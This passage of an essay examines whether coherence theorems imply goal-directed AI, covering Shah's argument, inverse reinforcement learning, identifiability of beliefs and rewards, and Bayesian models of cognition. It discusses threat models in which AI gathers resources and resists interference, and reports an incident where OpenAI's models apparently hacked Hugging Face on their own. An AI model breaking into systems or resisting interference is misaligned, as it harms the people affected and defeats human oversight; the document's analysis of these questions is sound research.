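If *r* lies strictly between 0 and 1, so does this prior. Some legitimate prior therefore makes the report correct, so no single such report can show that the doctor reasons badly. A report of 50 per cent is correct if the prior is about 1 per cent, a report of 90 per cent if it is about 8 per cent, and a report of 5 per cent if it is about one in 1,900.

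A further report can contradict the description if the describer keeps the prior and the test's accuracy fixed. A doctor who puts the chance of illness at 50 per cent after a positive result should put it at about one in 20,000 after a negative one. If the doctor says 25 per cent, the description is wrong. But a describer who may also choose the likelihoods can make it fit by supposing that the doctor has a prior of 40 per cent and thinks the test flags 75 per cent of ill people and 50 per cent of healthy ones. Those beliefs give exactly 50 and 25 per cent. Some combination of prior and likelihoods fits any such pair of reports, even if the doctor thinks illness is more likely after a negative result than after a positive one, because the describer can suppose that the doctor thinks healthy people test positive more often than ill ones.

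The test's accuracy is on record, which limits how we can describe the doctor. A doctor who believes different figures may be consistent, but is wrong about the test.

### A utility function for any choice of words

Language models offer a third construction, which is already part of how they produce text. For each token that might come next, the network computes a score, and the softmax rule turns the scores into probabilities:

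probability of a token = e^(its score) ÷ (sum of e^(score) over all tokens)

A program then draws one token at random with those probabilities. Suppose the text so far is "The cat sat on the", and the only candidates are "mat" with a score of 2, "sofa" with 1 and "moon" with 0. The exponentials are about 7.39, 2.72 and 1, so the probabilities are about 0.67, 0.24 and 0.09.

Economists use the same formula for human choices, in what they call a random-utility model. Each option has a fixed utility, the model adds a new random amount to it each time the person chooses, and the person takes the option with the highest total. If the random amounts are independent and follow a particular lopsided distribution, the Gumbel distribution, the softmax of the fixed utilities gives the probability of each choice.

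The reason is easier to see if we picture each option as an alarm clock that rings at random at an average rate of e^(utility). With Gumbel noise, the waiting time for each clock has the same distribution as e^(−total) for its option. The option with the highest total has the smallest e^(−total), so the person's choice corresponds to the clock that rings first. Each clock's chance of ringing first is its rate divided by the sum of all the rates. The clock for "mat" has a rate of 7.39 and the rates sum to 11.11, so it rings first 67 per cent of the time.

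A language model that picks its words by softmax is mathematically identical to a random-utility maximiser whose utilities are the model's scores for each word. A loaded die is also a random-utility maximiser if we take the logarithm of each face's probability as its utility, because softmax then returns the original probabilities. This works for any set of probabilities above zero, so having a utility function in this sense doesn't rule out any of them.

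Comparing different texts does not provide a test either, because the network computes new scores for each text, and the softmax rule does not connect the score of "mat" after one sentence with its score after another. The scores also rank tokens to print, so a high score for "mat" does not mean that the model favours mats. Experimenters who measure language models' utilities for described outcomes make a stronger claim, because they expect the same utilities to explain the answers to many different questions.

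### When two options count as the same

Shah's construction works because it treats every history as a separate outcome. Richard Ngo, an AI researcher, illustrates why this matters in *Coherent behaviour in the real world is an incoherent concept* (2019) with a traveller who pays $50 to go from San Francisco to San Jose, $50 to go on to Berkeley and $50 to return to San Francisco. If the outcomes are cities, the traveller has circular preferences and has spent $150 for nothing. The same choices can be coherent if the outcomes are whole journeys, because the traveller may simply like round trips.

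Philosophers knew about this problem long before it came up in AI. Some years after writing the essay, Shah recommended James Dreier's *Rational Preference* (1996) as a deeper treatment that already contained basically all of the essay's technical content. Dreier considers someone who chooses X over Y, then Y over Z, then Z over X. The Y in the first choice and the Y in the second were available at different times, and may have differed in other ways that mattered to the person. So no series of actual choices can prove on its own that someone has circular preferences. Dreier calls this way of distinguishing outcomes "Fine Individuation" and warns that it could make the axioms of decision theory trivial.

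Dreier's solution is to ask the person whether the two Ys were the same to them. If they say yes, their preferences are inconsistent. The answer is reasonable evidence about a person, but weaker evidence about a language model, because it is one more output of the same system and we would need some reason to think it describes whatever produced the earlier choices.

The describer can instead fix in advance which options count as the same, for example by treating all apples alike whatever else is on offer. But that rule is an assumption about what matters to the system, and it can be wrong. A polite guest may choose an apple over an orange when the bowl holds several apples, but choose the orange when only one apple is left. Under the rule, the guest looks inconsistent, even though a stable preference for not taking the last apple explains both choices.

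### Shah's argument

Shah used the construction over histories against a popular argument that advanced AI will be dangerous. Grace (2021), in *Coherence arguments imply a force for goal-directed behavior*, describes the underlying idea as the view that advanced AI will tend to be goal-directed, consistently doing whatever makes certain favoured outcomes more likely, and that this has to do with coherence. In the form that Shah attacked, the argument has four steps:

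1. An agent that violates the rules of probability and expected utility is using a strategy that it could improve on for certain in at least one situation, at no cost in any other.
2. If people could notice such a failure in an agent much cleverer than themselves, the agent could notice it too, and would fix it if that were worth the trouble.
3. A much cleverer agent will therefore look to us like an expected-utility maximiser.
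4. Expected-utility maximisers are dangerous, because they gather resources and resist interference for the sake of their goals.

The best-known source for the first three steps is Eliezer Yudkowsky, a founder of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, who argued that "sufficiently optimised agents appear coherent".

Shah accepted the third step but denied that it leads to the fourth. Shah argued that some behaviour is not goal-directed, although the construction proves that any behaviour maximises the expectation of some utility function. So we cannot infer that a system is goal-directed from the fact that it maximises some utility function.

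Shah used examples to argue that some behaviour has no goal. One is a robot that twitches because someone has connected its motors to a random number generator. The robot is not trying to twitch as much as possible. If it were, it might well guard its power supply. Yet even when it breaks down, we can still describe it as maximising utility by choosing a utility function that assigns 1 to breaking down at that moment. Shah gave no formal definition of goal-directedness, which leaves borderline cases open, but the twitching robot is not a borderline case.

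One objection is that the robot is stupid, while the argument was about intelligent machines. Shah answered that a system could in principle predict the world very well, and know how to change it, without this knowledge affecting what it did. Shah agreed that nobody would build such a system, but this is because of facts about the people who build AI, not because of a theorem.

In a later comment, Shah suggested imagining a world without chance, where an AI can foresee exactly what will happen. If AI is dangerous in our world, it should be dangerous there too. But there, von Neumann and Morgenstern's conditions require little more than that the AI's preferences aren't circular. It would be very odd if we could deduce from this that the AI will take over the world.

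Shah made a similar point about the common warning that a slightly wrong utility function could be catastrophic. Suppose a function gives 1 to some histories and 0 to the rest, and someone mistakenly gives 1 to a history in which a person stubs a toe. The harm from this slight error is only a stubbed toe. The warning makes more sense for a function that gets a broad concept wrong, such as whether people care that their experiences reflect reality. But coherence alone gives no reason to expect functions of that kind.

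Shah still thought that people would probably build goal-directed AI. Shah also expected a system with an explicitly represented utility function to usually be goal-directed, because anyone writing the function down would have to keep it fairly simple.

### Restricting utilities to outcomes

The most natural reply to Shah is that nobody meant utility functions over histories. Yudkowsky's examples are about being in a city or owning something. If utilities are assigned to states of the world at a given moment, paying to travel in a circle is a mistake.

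Ngo considered this restriction and still concluded that Shah was broadly right. The restriction rules out some sensible aims. A writer might want at least one person to read a book every year for the next thousand years, but a snapshot of the world in any one year may not show whether this has happened. Shah's example was a musician who wants to play a whole song and would not be satisfied with playing only the last note while falsely believing they had played the rest.

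The restriction rules out behaviour only if states are also coarse. A complete snapshot of the world includes clocks, memories and bank balances, so a traveller who gets back to San Francisco later and $150 poorer has not returned to the same state. Whoever describes the behaviour has to ignore most of these differences, and nothing in the theorem determines which ones.

Ngo noticed that, even with coarse states, an agent that is indifferent between all states can do anything without making a mistake. We would therefore also have to rule out too much indifference, which seems reasonable but is a further assumption. Ngo later came to doubt the definitions used in this analysis, but stood by its overall argument. In a comment on Grace's essay, Ngo argued that expected-utility maximisation, when defined by behaviour, applies to any agent.

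Wei Dai, a computer scientist, proposed a principled rule for deciding which differences to ignore. Two histories count as the same outcome if no optimisation process in our world, such as evolution, a training procedure or a person pursuing a plan, is likely to distinguish between them. No such process would favour one random pattern of twitches over another, so no utility function can single out the pattern that the robot produces. A function that is indifferent to everything would still fit the robot, so Dai's rule also needs a limit on indifference. With that limit, coherence excludes some behaviour, because the rule relies on an empirical view about what optimisation processes select for.

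### Counting the choices a system would have made

Another reply is that we often know more about a system than its actual history, because we can work out what it would have done in other circumstances. Knowing how it would act at every point doesn't rule out a utility function, since Shah's construction already assumes that. But if we also know how it would choose between any two lotteries whose prizes are complete histories, we could find that its preferences are circular. No utility function would fit those preferences, even though each history is a separate outcome.

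Shah agreed that calling a system an expected-utility maximiser has content if we know its choices in this wider sense. Those choices are hard to discover. No one can give a system its choice of two complete histories of the universe, and the offer would itself be part of what happened. We can describe histories to a language model and ask which it prefers, but that assumes its answers match what it would do.

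The reviewer who raised the point had simpler cases in mind, such as a bacterium swimming to find food. Its energy is limited, and we have good independent reason to think that food matters to it and swimming for its own sake does not. If it regularly took a longer route to the same food, it would be wasting energy, and it would be false to call it efficient. Shah accepted this too, because the essay had dealt only with arguments that assume nothing about a system except that it is intelligent, and a biologist studying a bacterium knows much more about it than that.

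### What the theorem assumes

In a review of Shah's essay, the mathematician and AI researcher Vanessa Kosoy agreed that theorems like von Neumann and Morgenstern's do not imply goal-directed behaviour, but thought that Shah had misread Yudkowsky. On Kosoy's reading, Yudkowsky starts from an agent that is already goal-directed and uses the theorems to show that expected utility is the right mathematical model for it. Shah's counterexamples do not refute that claim, because the twitching robot has no goal.

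Kosoy added that the claim is not much use as it stands, because even if we know a system has goals, calling it an expected-utility maximiser is vacuous without further constraints. Kosoy concluded that researchers should look for better assumptions. Kosoy also had a practical reason to study goal-directed systems, since people may need powerful ones to defend themselves against dangerous AI.

Shah replied that readers had taken the stronger claim from Yudkowsky's work, whether or not Yudkowsky intended it, and that the essay was meant to correct them. Shah and Kosoy agree on the mathematics. If Kosoy is right about what Yudkowsky meant, the case for expecting AI to be goal-directed needs a different argument.

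Ronny Fernandez suggested asking whether an expected-utility model is the best model available, rather than just whether it fits. The easiest way to predict a chess program is to ask which move would help it win. But a short program that prints "twitch" over and over predicts the twitching robot as well as one that models the whole world and searches for the action that maximises some peculiar utility function. On Fernandez's view, a system is goal-directed if the shortest program that predicts its behaviour treats it as an expected-utility maximiser. More loosely, a system seems goal-directed to you if treating it as an expected-utility maximiser is your own best way of predicting it.

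This does exclude something, and it explains what is wrong with the all-or-nothing utility function. Shah objected that the looser version depends as much on the observer as on the system. Many people's best model of a laptop is that it wants something, but they should not conclude that it will take over the world. The shortest-program version avoids this objection but is hard to apply to a new AI system, because finding the program that best predicts the system requires knowing how it behaves in the situations we are worried about.

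### Does training remove preferences over histories?

In July 2026, the AI model-sharing platform Hugging Face disclosed a security breach, and OpenAI then admitted that its models were responsible (Moon, 2026, *OpenAI admits its models hacked Hugging Face on their own*). A commenter on Shah's essay, apparently referring to this incident, argued that Shah had missed the point of the original argument.

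Suppose an AI will pay a penny each time to swap a banana for an apple, an apple for a cherry, and a cherry for a banana. A trader can make all three swaps with it and collect three cents. The commenter granted that the AI might have a preference over histories that favours this kind of trading. But reinforcement learning, which adjusts a system to earn higher scores, would remove such a preference, because trading in circles loses points in almost any environment that scores later results. The commenter thought that evolution had removed such preferences from animals in the same way, and that AI systems with arbitrary local preferences would have been too incoherent to break into Hugging Face.

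Another participant replied that the argument for danger must establish both that outcomes matter to the AI and what a highly competent AI will do if they matter. Shah's point was that coherence cannot establish the first part. Reinforcement learning can make outcomes matter to a model, and the participant thought developers were already training models this way. The participant also strongly expected powerful AI to care almost exclusively about outcomes, but considered this an empirical expectation that no theorem supports.

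The reply is right, because the commenter defended the original argument by adding the kind of premise Shah said it needed, in this case one about training. That premise is plausible and, unlike the bare claim that an AI maximises some utility function, it is testable.

Training removes circular preferences only if they lower the system's score in the training environment. A robot scored on its final cash will probably stop paying for round trips, but one scored on following a prescribed route may come to prefer the route itself, which is a preference over histories rather than final outcomes. Whether systems become more consistent as they become more capable is an empirical question. Even when training scores only outcomes, the system may pursue the wrong one, as when a warehouse robot aims for red doors instead of its intended goal.

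## Why choices alone do not separate beliefs, goals and errors

An agent's choices depend on what it believes, what it wants and how well it reasons, and an observer who sees only the choices can often explain them by adjusting any of the three. If the observer fixes in advance which outcomes count as the same, a description of the agent can be proved wrong. But several descriptions may still fit the same choices equally well and then predict different choices in a new situation. Economists call this an identification problem, meaning that the available data do not single out one set of beliefs, goals and decision rule.

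### Trading probability against utility

Imagine a stallholder who decides each morning whether to stock sunglasses or umbrellas. Sun and rain are equally likely. Sunglasses are worth 10 in the sun and 0 in the rain, and umbrellas are worth 0 in the sun and 8 in the rain. The expected utilities are:

sunglasses: 0.5 × 10 + 0.5 × 0 = 5

umbrellas: 0.5 × 0 + 0.5 × 8 = 4

The stallholder therefore stocks sunglasses. Now suppose that the stallholder gives sun a probability of only 0.2, but values sunglasses at 25 on a sunny day and umbrellas at 5 on a rainy one:

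sunglasses: 0.2 × 25 + 0.8 × 0 = 5

umbrellas: 0.2 × 0 + 0.8 × 5 = 4

The expected utilities are the same as before. The first description fits someone who has no idea what the weather will do. The second fits someone who expects rain but cares much more about doing well on a sunny day, perhaps because the takings would pay for an evening at the beach.

This works for any agent and any number of states of the world. Each state contributes one term to an option's expected utility: its probability *p* times the utility *u* of what the option yields there. If we multiply a state's probability by a positive factor *k* and divide all the utilities in that state by *k*, the term stays the same:

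(*k* × *p*) × (*u* ÷ *k*) = *p* × *u*

In the example, *k* is 0.4 for sun and 1.6 for rain. The new probabilities must add up to one. If they don't, we can divide each by their total, which scales every option's expected utility by the same factor and so doesn't change the ranking. An observer can therefore assign the stallholder any probability of sun strictly between 0 and 1 and still reproduce every choice between goods whose value depends on the weather.

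Giving the stallholder new evidence does not help separate the two descriptions. If dark clouds are four times as likely before rain as before sun, the value of umbrellas relative to sunglasses rises fourfold under both descriptions, and both predict a switch to umbrellas. The predictions differ if a trusted forecaster puts the chance of sun at 0.3 and the stallholder adopts that number. On the first description, sunglasses are then worth 0.3 × 10 = 3 and umbrellas 0.7 × 8 = 5.6. On the second, sunglasses are worth 7.5 and umbrellas 3.5. The first description therefore predicts umbrellas and the second sunglasses, although they agreed about every earlier choice.

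The usual way to remove this freedom is to assume that utility does not depend on the state, so a given prize is worth the same in every state. Suppose the 10 and the 8 are takings in pounds. The first description values a pound at 1 in any weather, while the second values it at 2.5 in the sun and 0.625 in the rain. If a pound must be worth the same in both states, the same factor must apply to both. Because the probabilities add up to one, that factor must be 1, and the stallholder's probability of sun must be 0.5.

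Savage's derivation of probabilities from preferences assumes that an outcome's value doesn't depend on which state of the world occurs, and choices cannot confirm this. *The Problem of State-Dependent Utility* (Baccelli 2019) discusses an example with two currencies. Suppose a dollar will buy one euro if the government wins an election and half a euro if it loses, and a bettor is indifferent between getting a dollar after a win and getting a dollar after a loss. If a dollar is worth the same to the bettor in both cases, the bettor must think a win has a probability of one half. If a euro is worth the same in both cases, a dollar is worth twice as much after a win, so the bettor must think a win has a probability of one third. The bettor's choices satisfy Savage's conditions either way.

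Choices reveal more when the agent can influence which state occurs. Suppose one option raises the probability of the first state from 0.5 to 0.75. The factors 0.4 and 1.6 would turn 0.75 and 0.25 into 0.3 and 0.4, which add up to 0.7 rather than 1. Scaling up the probabilities for this option alone would change its value relative to the others, so the alternative description no longer fits. Baccelli proves that no alternative description fits if the agent has enough different ways of influencing the states. The proof assumes that all ways of exerting influence are equally burdensome to the agent, which is a major restriction. It also assumes that the value of a prize in a given state does not depend on which option led to it.

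The same proof covers some agents that have no influence over the states and do not maximise expected utility. For example, a very cautious agent might hold several probability estimates and judge each option by the estimate under which that option does worst. It then uses different probabilities for different options, and its choices may be enough to identify its beliefs. Choices are never enough to identify the beliefs of an agent that maximises expected utility and cannot influence the states.

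### Inferring a reward from behaviour

AI researchers have studied a similar problem since the late 1990s. In reinforcement learning, a reward function assigns a numerical score to each situation or step. Inverse reinforcement learning tries to infer this function from behaviour. Ng and Russell (2000), in *Algorithms for inverse reinforcement learning*, suggested using it to learn skills from experts and to find out what a natural system, such as an animal, is optimising.

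Ng and Russell found that the observed behaviour is usually optimal under a large set of reward functions, a problem they called degeneracy. This set always includes a reward of zero everywhere, because every behaviour is optimal under it. They proposed choosing the reward function under which the observed behaviour beats the alternatives by the widest margin. This is a sensible convention, but it adds no evidence about the agent's goal.

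Some of this ambiguity is harmless. Skalse, Farrugia-Roberts and colleagues (2022), in *Invariance in Policy Optimisation and Partial Identifiability in Reward Learning*, call it tolerable for a given purpose if every reward function that fits the data would serve that purpose equally well. For example, doubling all the rewards is as harmless as doubling all the utilities. Giving a robot 3 points for entering a corridor and taking them back when it leaves is also harmless, if the amounts are adjusted for any discount the robot applies to later rewards.

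Skalse and colleagues worked out what an observer could learn from unlimited data of various kinds. Comparisons from someone who makes mistakes can be more informative than those from someone who never does. Suppose a person chooses between two routes by the softmax rule, making more mistakes when the routes are closer in value. If they pick the better route 73 per cent of the time, it is better by 1 unit, and if they pick it 88 per cent of the time, by 2. Someone who never errs would pick it every time in both cases, which reveals the order of the routes but not the gap between them. These gaps matter whenever outcomes are uncertain, as in the umbrella example. This advantage depends on the mistakes following the assumed rule, and people's mistakes rarely follow it exactly.

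Most kinds of data are good enough for finding the best behaviour in the environment where the observer collected them, but they may be useless in a different environment. Suppose that a lift takes a robot to the first or the second floor with equal probability, and that the lift is worth 5 to the robot on average. The robot prefers the stairs, which are worth 6. Reaching the first and second floors might be worth 5 and 5, 10 and 0, 0 and 10, or even 1,000 and −990, and the robot would behave the same way in each case. In a new building where the lift always stops at the first floor, the robot should take the lift if reaching that floor is worth 10 or 1,000, and the stairs if it is worth 5 or 0.

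Skalse and colleagues proved that this problem is general. If a new environment changes the probabilities of an action's results, then for any value we choose, some reward function fits the old data perfectly and gives the action that value in the new environment. The proof requires that rewards can depend on where an action leads, and it puts no limit on their size. Someone with good reason to rule out such reward functions can still make predictions, but that reason cannot come from the observed behaviour.

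### What chosen experiments can identify

One remedy is to watch the robot in the second building as well. Amin and Singh (2016), in *Towards Resolving Unidentifiability in Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, studied an observer who can choose the environments. In one of their examples, an agent in a maze always takes the shortest route to a square *x*. Only *x* may be rewarding, or another square, *y*, may have a smaller reward that the agent collects when *y* lies on a shortest route to *x*. Moving the walls can settle the question. If the agent goes to *y* when *y* is 4 steps away and *x* is 11, *y* must be rewarding.

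If the experimenter can build any environment, a short procedure identifies the whole reward function. First, the experimenter pairs up the places and lets the agent either stay where it is or move to the other place in the pair. A knockout tournament of these choices identifies the agent's favourite place, and another identifies its least favourite. Then, at each remaining place, the agent chooses between staying and taking a gamble that leads to either its favourite or its least favourite place. The experimenter adjusts the odds until the gamble is exactly as good as staying. Since the experimenter can test many places at once, 100 places need about seven rounds to find the best, seven to find the worst, and seven to locate the others to within one per cent of the difference in reward between the best and worst.

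The result is unique except for the choice of zero and unit, as in von Neumann and Morgenstern's theorem. Even so, no experiment can rule out a constant reward.

Real experimenters have less control. Amin and Singh also simulated an experimenter who could only move the walls of a ten-by-ten maze, in which one square had a reward of 10, five had a reward of 1 and the rest had none. They tried many different mazes, inferring the rewards from one maze at a time, and the smallest error was still more than 5.

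The procedure prevents changes in probability from being offset by changes in utility because the experimenter sets the odds of each gamble and assumes that the agent knows them. It also assumes that the agent always acts optimally and has the same reward function in every new environment. Arghal, Chen and colleagues consider such assumptions unlikely to hold for agents built on language models (*A Behavioural and Representational Evaluation of Goal-Directedness in Language Model Agents*, 2026).

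One of their experiments shows why the assumption of optimal behaviour matters. They asked GPT-OSS-20B, an OpenAI language model, to walk through a grid to a goal square. Some grids contained a key that opened nothing. The model picked it up in 17 per cent of runs, and three quarters of its wasted moves were towards the key. An observer who assumed optimal behaviour would have to conclude that the model valued the key, while one who assumed that it only wanted to reach the goal would call the same moves mistakes.

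### Telling goals from mistakes

Armstrong and Mindermann (2017), in *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents*, asked what an observer can infer about an agent without knowing how rational it is. They divided the agent into a reward function and a planner, which turns any reward function into behaviour and contains all the agent's skills and biases. The observer tries to infer both parts from the behaviour.

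Any reward function fits any behaviour, because there is always a planner that ignores the reward and produces that behaviour anyway. Like the all-or-nothing utility function, this is trivial, and the natural response is to prefer the simplest explanation. Armstrong and Mindermann measured simplicity by the length of the shortest computer program that specifies both the planner and the reward function. They found that several absurd explanations are about as simple as an explanation can be:

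- The agent wants nothing, and its planner produces this behaviour whatever the reward.
- The agent gets a reward for doing exactly what it does, and always takes the largest immediate reward.
- The agent gets a penalty for doing exactly what it does, and always takes the largest immediate penalty.

Each of these explanations consists of a description of the behaviour plus a few lines of code. No explanation can be much shorter, because running its planner on its reward function produces the behaviour.

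Simplicity does not even determine whether the agent wants something or its opposite. Suppose a chess player usually finds good moves but blunders when short of time. We could say that the player wants to win and makes mistakes under time pressure. We could also say that the player wants to lose, but is so bad at losing that they usually play winning moves and manage to play losing ones only when short of time. The second explanation just reverses the sign of the reward and makes the planner reverse it back, which adds almost nothing to the length of the program.

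These results assume a reasonable programming language, in which operations such as reversing a sign are short. One could invent a language in which the sensible explanation is the shortest, but only by building that explanation into the language. Armstrong and Mindermann also conjectured that the sensible explanation is usually much more complex than the absurd ones. One of their reasons is that a full account of human irrationality needs a lot of detail. For example, irrelevant numbers affect what people will pay for chocolate more than what they will pay for wine, and the account would have to include the size of that difference. The conjecture is plausible, but the problem of the reversed sign does not depend on it.

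This problem also affects Fernandez's shortest-program test of goal-directedness. Even if the shortest program models a system as an expected-utility maximiser, another program of nearly the same length will model it as having the opposite goal.

More observation would not show which explanation is right, because Armstrong and Mindermann already assume that the observer knows what the agent would do in every situation. The explanations all predict this same behaviour, but they differ on what would help the agent and what it would do if it planned better. For example, whether good coaching would lead a player to win or lose more games depends on which the player wants. To predict how the next version of an AI system will behave if it has the same goals but makes fewer mistakes, we need to know which parts of its current behaviour are mistakes.

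People often agree about what someone else wants and where they went wrong. Armstrong and Mindermann conclude that people must therefore share assumptions about goals and mistakes that they did not get from observing behaviour. Those assumptions may not suit a trained network, but knowing how developers trained it may provide better ones.

### Predicting an agent whose goal is known

Suppose that the observer knows what an AI system is trying to achieve, and that the system makes no mistakes in pursuing it. Could the observer then predict what it will do in a new environment? Bellot, Richens and Everitt (2025), in *The Limits of Predicting Agents from Behaviour*, show that the answer may still be no, because the system's beliefs about the new environment remain unknown. They make four assumptions:

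- The AI acts as if it had a causal world model, which contains a set of variables and rules for how each depends on the others and on hidden factors.
- It makes the decision that has the highest expected utility according to that model.
- The observer's data include the utility obtained and the results of every available decision in the training environment.
- The AI's model is right about the effects of every decision in the training environment. They call this grounding.

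An AI is weakly predictable in a new environment if the observer can rule out at least one decision because another decision is better in every world model that fits the data. It is strongly predictable if the observer can rule out every decision but one.

The paper's main example is a medical AI that chooses between two treatments, here labelled A and B. The patients belong to five equally common types, which the observer cannot tell apart directly. Blood pressure has two levels, 0 and 1. The AI must now treat patients who also take a second drug, which sets their blood pressure to 1. The table shows which treatments work for each type in training, and which would work alongside the second drug according to two world models.

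| Patient type | Blood pressure in training | Works in training | Works with second drug, first model | Works with second drug, second model |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | B | B | B |
| 2 | 0 | B | neither | A |
| 3 | 0 | A | B | A |
| 4 | 1 | both | both | both |
| 5 | 0 | neither | B | A |

In training, A works for 40 per cent of patients and B for 60 per cent, so the AI should choose B. Both world models reproduce these results exactly, and no amount of training data could distinguish them. But they give different probabilities for the patients who take the second drug. In the first model, A works with probability 0.2 and B with 0.8, so the AI should choose B. In the second, A works with probability 0.8 and B with 0.4, so it should choose A.

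The observer can still work out some limits on the AI's beliefs. The second drug changes nothing for the 40 per cent of patients who were already at level 1. A works for half of them and B works for all of them, so A must work for at least 20 per cent of all patients and B for at least 40 per cent. The other 60 per cent never appeared at level 1 in training, so each treatment might work for all of them or for none. The AI's probability that A will work must therefore be between 0.2 and 0.8, and its probability that B will work between 0.4 and 1. It might think that A is better by as much as 0.4, or that B is better by as much as 0.8. The observer can rule out an AI that thinks A is better by 0.5, but cannot rule out the AI choosing either treatment, so the AI is not even weakly predictable.

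The outcome would be different if the new condition had been more common in training. Suppose 80 per cent of the training patients had been at level 1, with the same success rates at that level. B would then work for at least 80 per cent of the patients who take the second drug. A would work for at most 60 per cent (half of the 80 per cent plus all of the remaining 20), so the AI would have to choose B. With these success rates, the observer can rule out A once more than two thirds of the training patients are at level 1.

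The main theorem extends this comparison to any change that fixes some variables at known values. An observer can rule out a decision if its best case, across all the world models that fit the data, is worse than the worst case of some other decision. If no decision can be ruled out this way, then for any two decisions, one is better under some world models that fit the data perfectly and the other is better under others, so a larger sample or a better analysis of the same data would not settle which to choose.

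Training in several environments narrows the limits, because the AI's world model has to be right about all of them. An observer who knows that something about blood pressure has changed, but not how, cannot rule anything out. With partial information about the change, they can rule out some possibilities. Suppose the AI moves to a population of older patients, 90 per cent of whom are at level 1, compared with 40 per cent in training, and the observer does not know why the percentages differ. For patients at level 1, the observer can show that the AI does not think A is better than B by more than about 0.55, but the method gives no limit on how much better it might think B is.

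Bellot and colleagues also relaxed their assumptions. If the AI's beliefs about the training environment can be slightly wrong, by up to 0.1 on a standard measure of the distance between probability distributions, the limits of 0.4 and 0.8 in the original example rise to 0.55 and 0.88. The AI may also have learned a goal that differs from the intended one. If its goal is met in at least 90 per cent of the cases where the intended goal is met, the limits are 0.64 and 0.82. If the observer knows nothing about how the two goals are related, there are no limits.

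Some of the AI's beliefs are even harder to infer, such as those about whether a patient would have fared differently as a member of another social group. Any behaviour is compatible with the AI thinking that this would make no difference, and also with it thinking that the difference would be large. So behaviour alone can never show that the AI means to be unfair, or that it is close to being fair. Beliefs about harm are a little easier to infer. B fails for only 40 per cent of the training patients, so the AI cannot think that giving B instead of A harms more than 40 per cent of them.

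The limits allow for every world model that fits the data, including ones that no doctor would take seriously, such as the model in which A suddenly works for everyone whose blood pressure the second drug has changed. An AI that has learned from a large medical literature may well have a more sensible model. Bellot and colleagues show that some knowledge of the causal structure, such as which variables share hidden causes, gives tighter limits. But the AI's choices in training cannot show whether it has that knowledge. Researchers can find out directly by observing what it chooses for patients who take the second drug. If that is too dangerous, they need another kind of evidence, such as the AI's internal activity.

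## What turns a rational-agent description into a prediction

A rational-agent description can fit every recorded choice without predicting the next one, because different combinations of beliefs, goals and mistakes can explain the same choices. It becomes a prediction when it meets four requirements. Researchers must fix its assumptions before the test, it must succeed in a new setting without being refitted, it must do better than a rival account that contains no beliefs or goals, and the comparison must penalise it for any flexibility it had. These requirements apply to specific models, since a general framework predicts no particular behaviour.

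### Fixing the assumptions first

In the medical example, a positive result multiplies the odds of illness by 99.5, so a doctor who then puts the chance of illness at 50 per cent must have started from odds of 1 to 99.5. Some prior would fit any first report, but that report uses up the freedom to choose the prior. Suppose the patient now tests positive on a second test, which is just as accurate and whose errors are unrelated to those of the first:

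posterior odds = (1 ÷ 99.5) × 99.5 × 99.5 = 99.5

posterior = 99.5 ÷ 100.5 ≈ 0.99

The doctor must now report about 99 per cent. If the doctor says 70 per cent, the description is wrong.

The describer can still rescue the description by supposing that the doctor expects the two tests to make the same mistakes, perhaps because a harmless antibody sets off both. The second result then counts for less, by an amount that depends on how often the doctor thinks the second test flags healthy people whom the first has already flagged. If the doctor's figure is 1 per cent, the doctor is treating the errors as unrelated and should report 99 per cent. If it is 43 per cent, the report should be 70 per cent. If it is 99.5 per cent, the second test adds nothing and the report should stay at 50 per cent. A describer who picks this figure after hearing the second report can fit any answer from about 50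 per cent upwards. If the describer accepts the published accuracy of each test, only a clear drop below 50 per cent would still contradict the description.

Tests often share errors, so the assumption may well be true, but the describer added it after hearing the answer. Hospital records of healthy people who took both tests would show how often the errors coincide. If the second test repeats a fifth of the first one's false alarms, a doctor who knows this should report 83 per cent, and the description can be refuted again.

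In a laboratory, the experimenter can set these quantities directly. Zednik and Jäkel's *Bayesian reverse-engineering considered as a research strategy for cognitive science* describes a task in which people sort white bars into two categories by length. Bars in category A average 10 cm and bars in category B average 12 cm. Both categories have a standard deviation of 1 cm and are equally common. The experimenter can therefore calculate, before testing anyone, that a person trying to make as few mistakes as possible should answer A for bars shorter than 11 cm and B for longer ones.

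### Estimating a prior instead of assuming the best one

Real participants are often biased towards one answer. Suppose one switches from A to B at 11.5 cm. That refutes the claim that this person sorts the bars optimally, but the person may still be applying Bayes' rule to a mistaken prior. In 2017 the psychologist Sean Tauber and three colleagues argued that a Bayesian model need not include any claim of optimality. A researcher can estimate the prior from people's answers and use the model to describe what they believe.

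In the bar task the estimate is easy to calculate. With these averages, the best cut-off for a given prior is:

cut-off = 11 + (variance ÷ 2) × ln(probability of A ÷ probability of B)

The variance is 1, so a cut-off of 11.5 cm means that the logarithm is 1. The participant must think that A is about 2.7 times as common as B, which gives A a probability of 0.73.

This prior was chosen to fit the cut-off, so the fit is no evidence that the participant holds it. The evidence has to come from another setting. If the experimenter doubles the standard deviation to 2 cm, raising the variance to 4, and lets the participant see how much more the bars now vary, the same prior implies a cut-off of 13 cm. A participant who had simply learned to call anything over 11.5 cm "long" would stay at 11.5 cm.

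### Success without refitting

A test that fits beliefs or utilities in one setting and predicts behaviour in another without refitting is a transfer test. Maloney and Mamassian (2009), in *Bayesian decision theory as a model of human visual perception*, proposed such tests because they thought that near-optimal performance was weak evidence of Bayesian inference. Their reasoning goes as follows:

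1. In a typical experiment, people practise with several combinations of prior and sensory noise, and receive feedback.
2. After enough practice, they respond almost as well as an ideal Bayesian.
3. A learner with a look-up table could do the same. It would store one response for each combination and improve each by trial and error, without representing any probabilities.
4. The experimenter then introduces a new combination. A Bayesian who already knows the prior, and can see how noisy the evidence is, should combine the two correctly straight away. The table has no entry for the new combination, so its owner needs more feedback.
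5. The first responses to the new combination therefore show which kind of learner the person is.

Yoshiyuki Sato and Konrad Körding ran such a test in 2014, and people passed it, according to Kiryakova, Aston and colleagues (2020) in *Bayesian transfer in a complex spatial localization task*. Participants practised for 400 trials with one prior and two levels of sensory noise. The prior then became wider or narrower, and for 200 trials they saw it with only one of the noise levels. When the other level returned, without feedback, they immediately weighted the sensory evidence differently from before.

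Kiryakova and her colleagues tried a harder version, and people failed it. Their 26 participants looked for an octopus hidden along a line on a screen, and eight scattered dots roughly indicated its position. White octopuses hid around one point and black ones around another. The standard deviation of their positions was 1 per cent of the screen's width for one colour and 2.5 per cent for the other. After three blocks of 300 trials with dots whose standard deviation was 0.6 or 3 per cent, the experimenters introduced dots with a standard deviation of 6 per cent.

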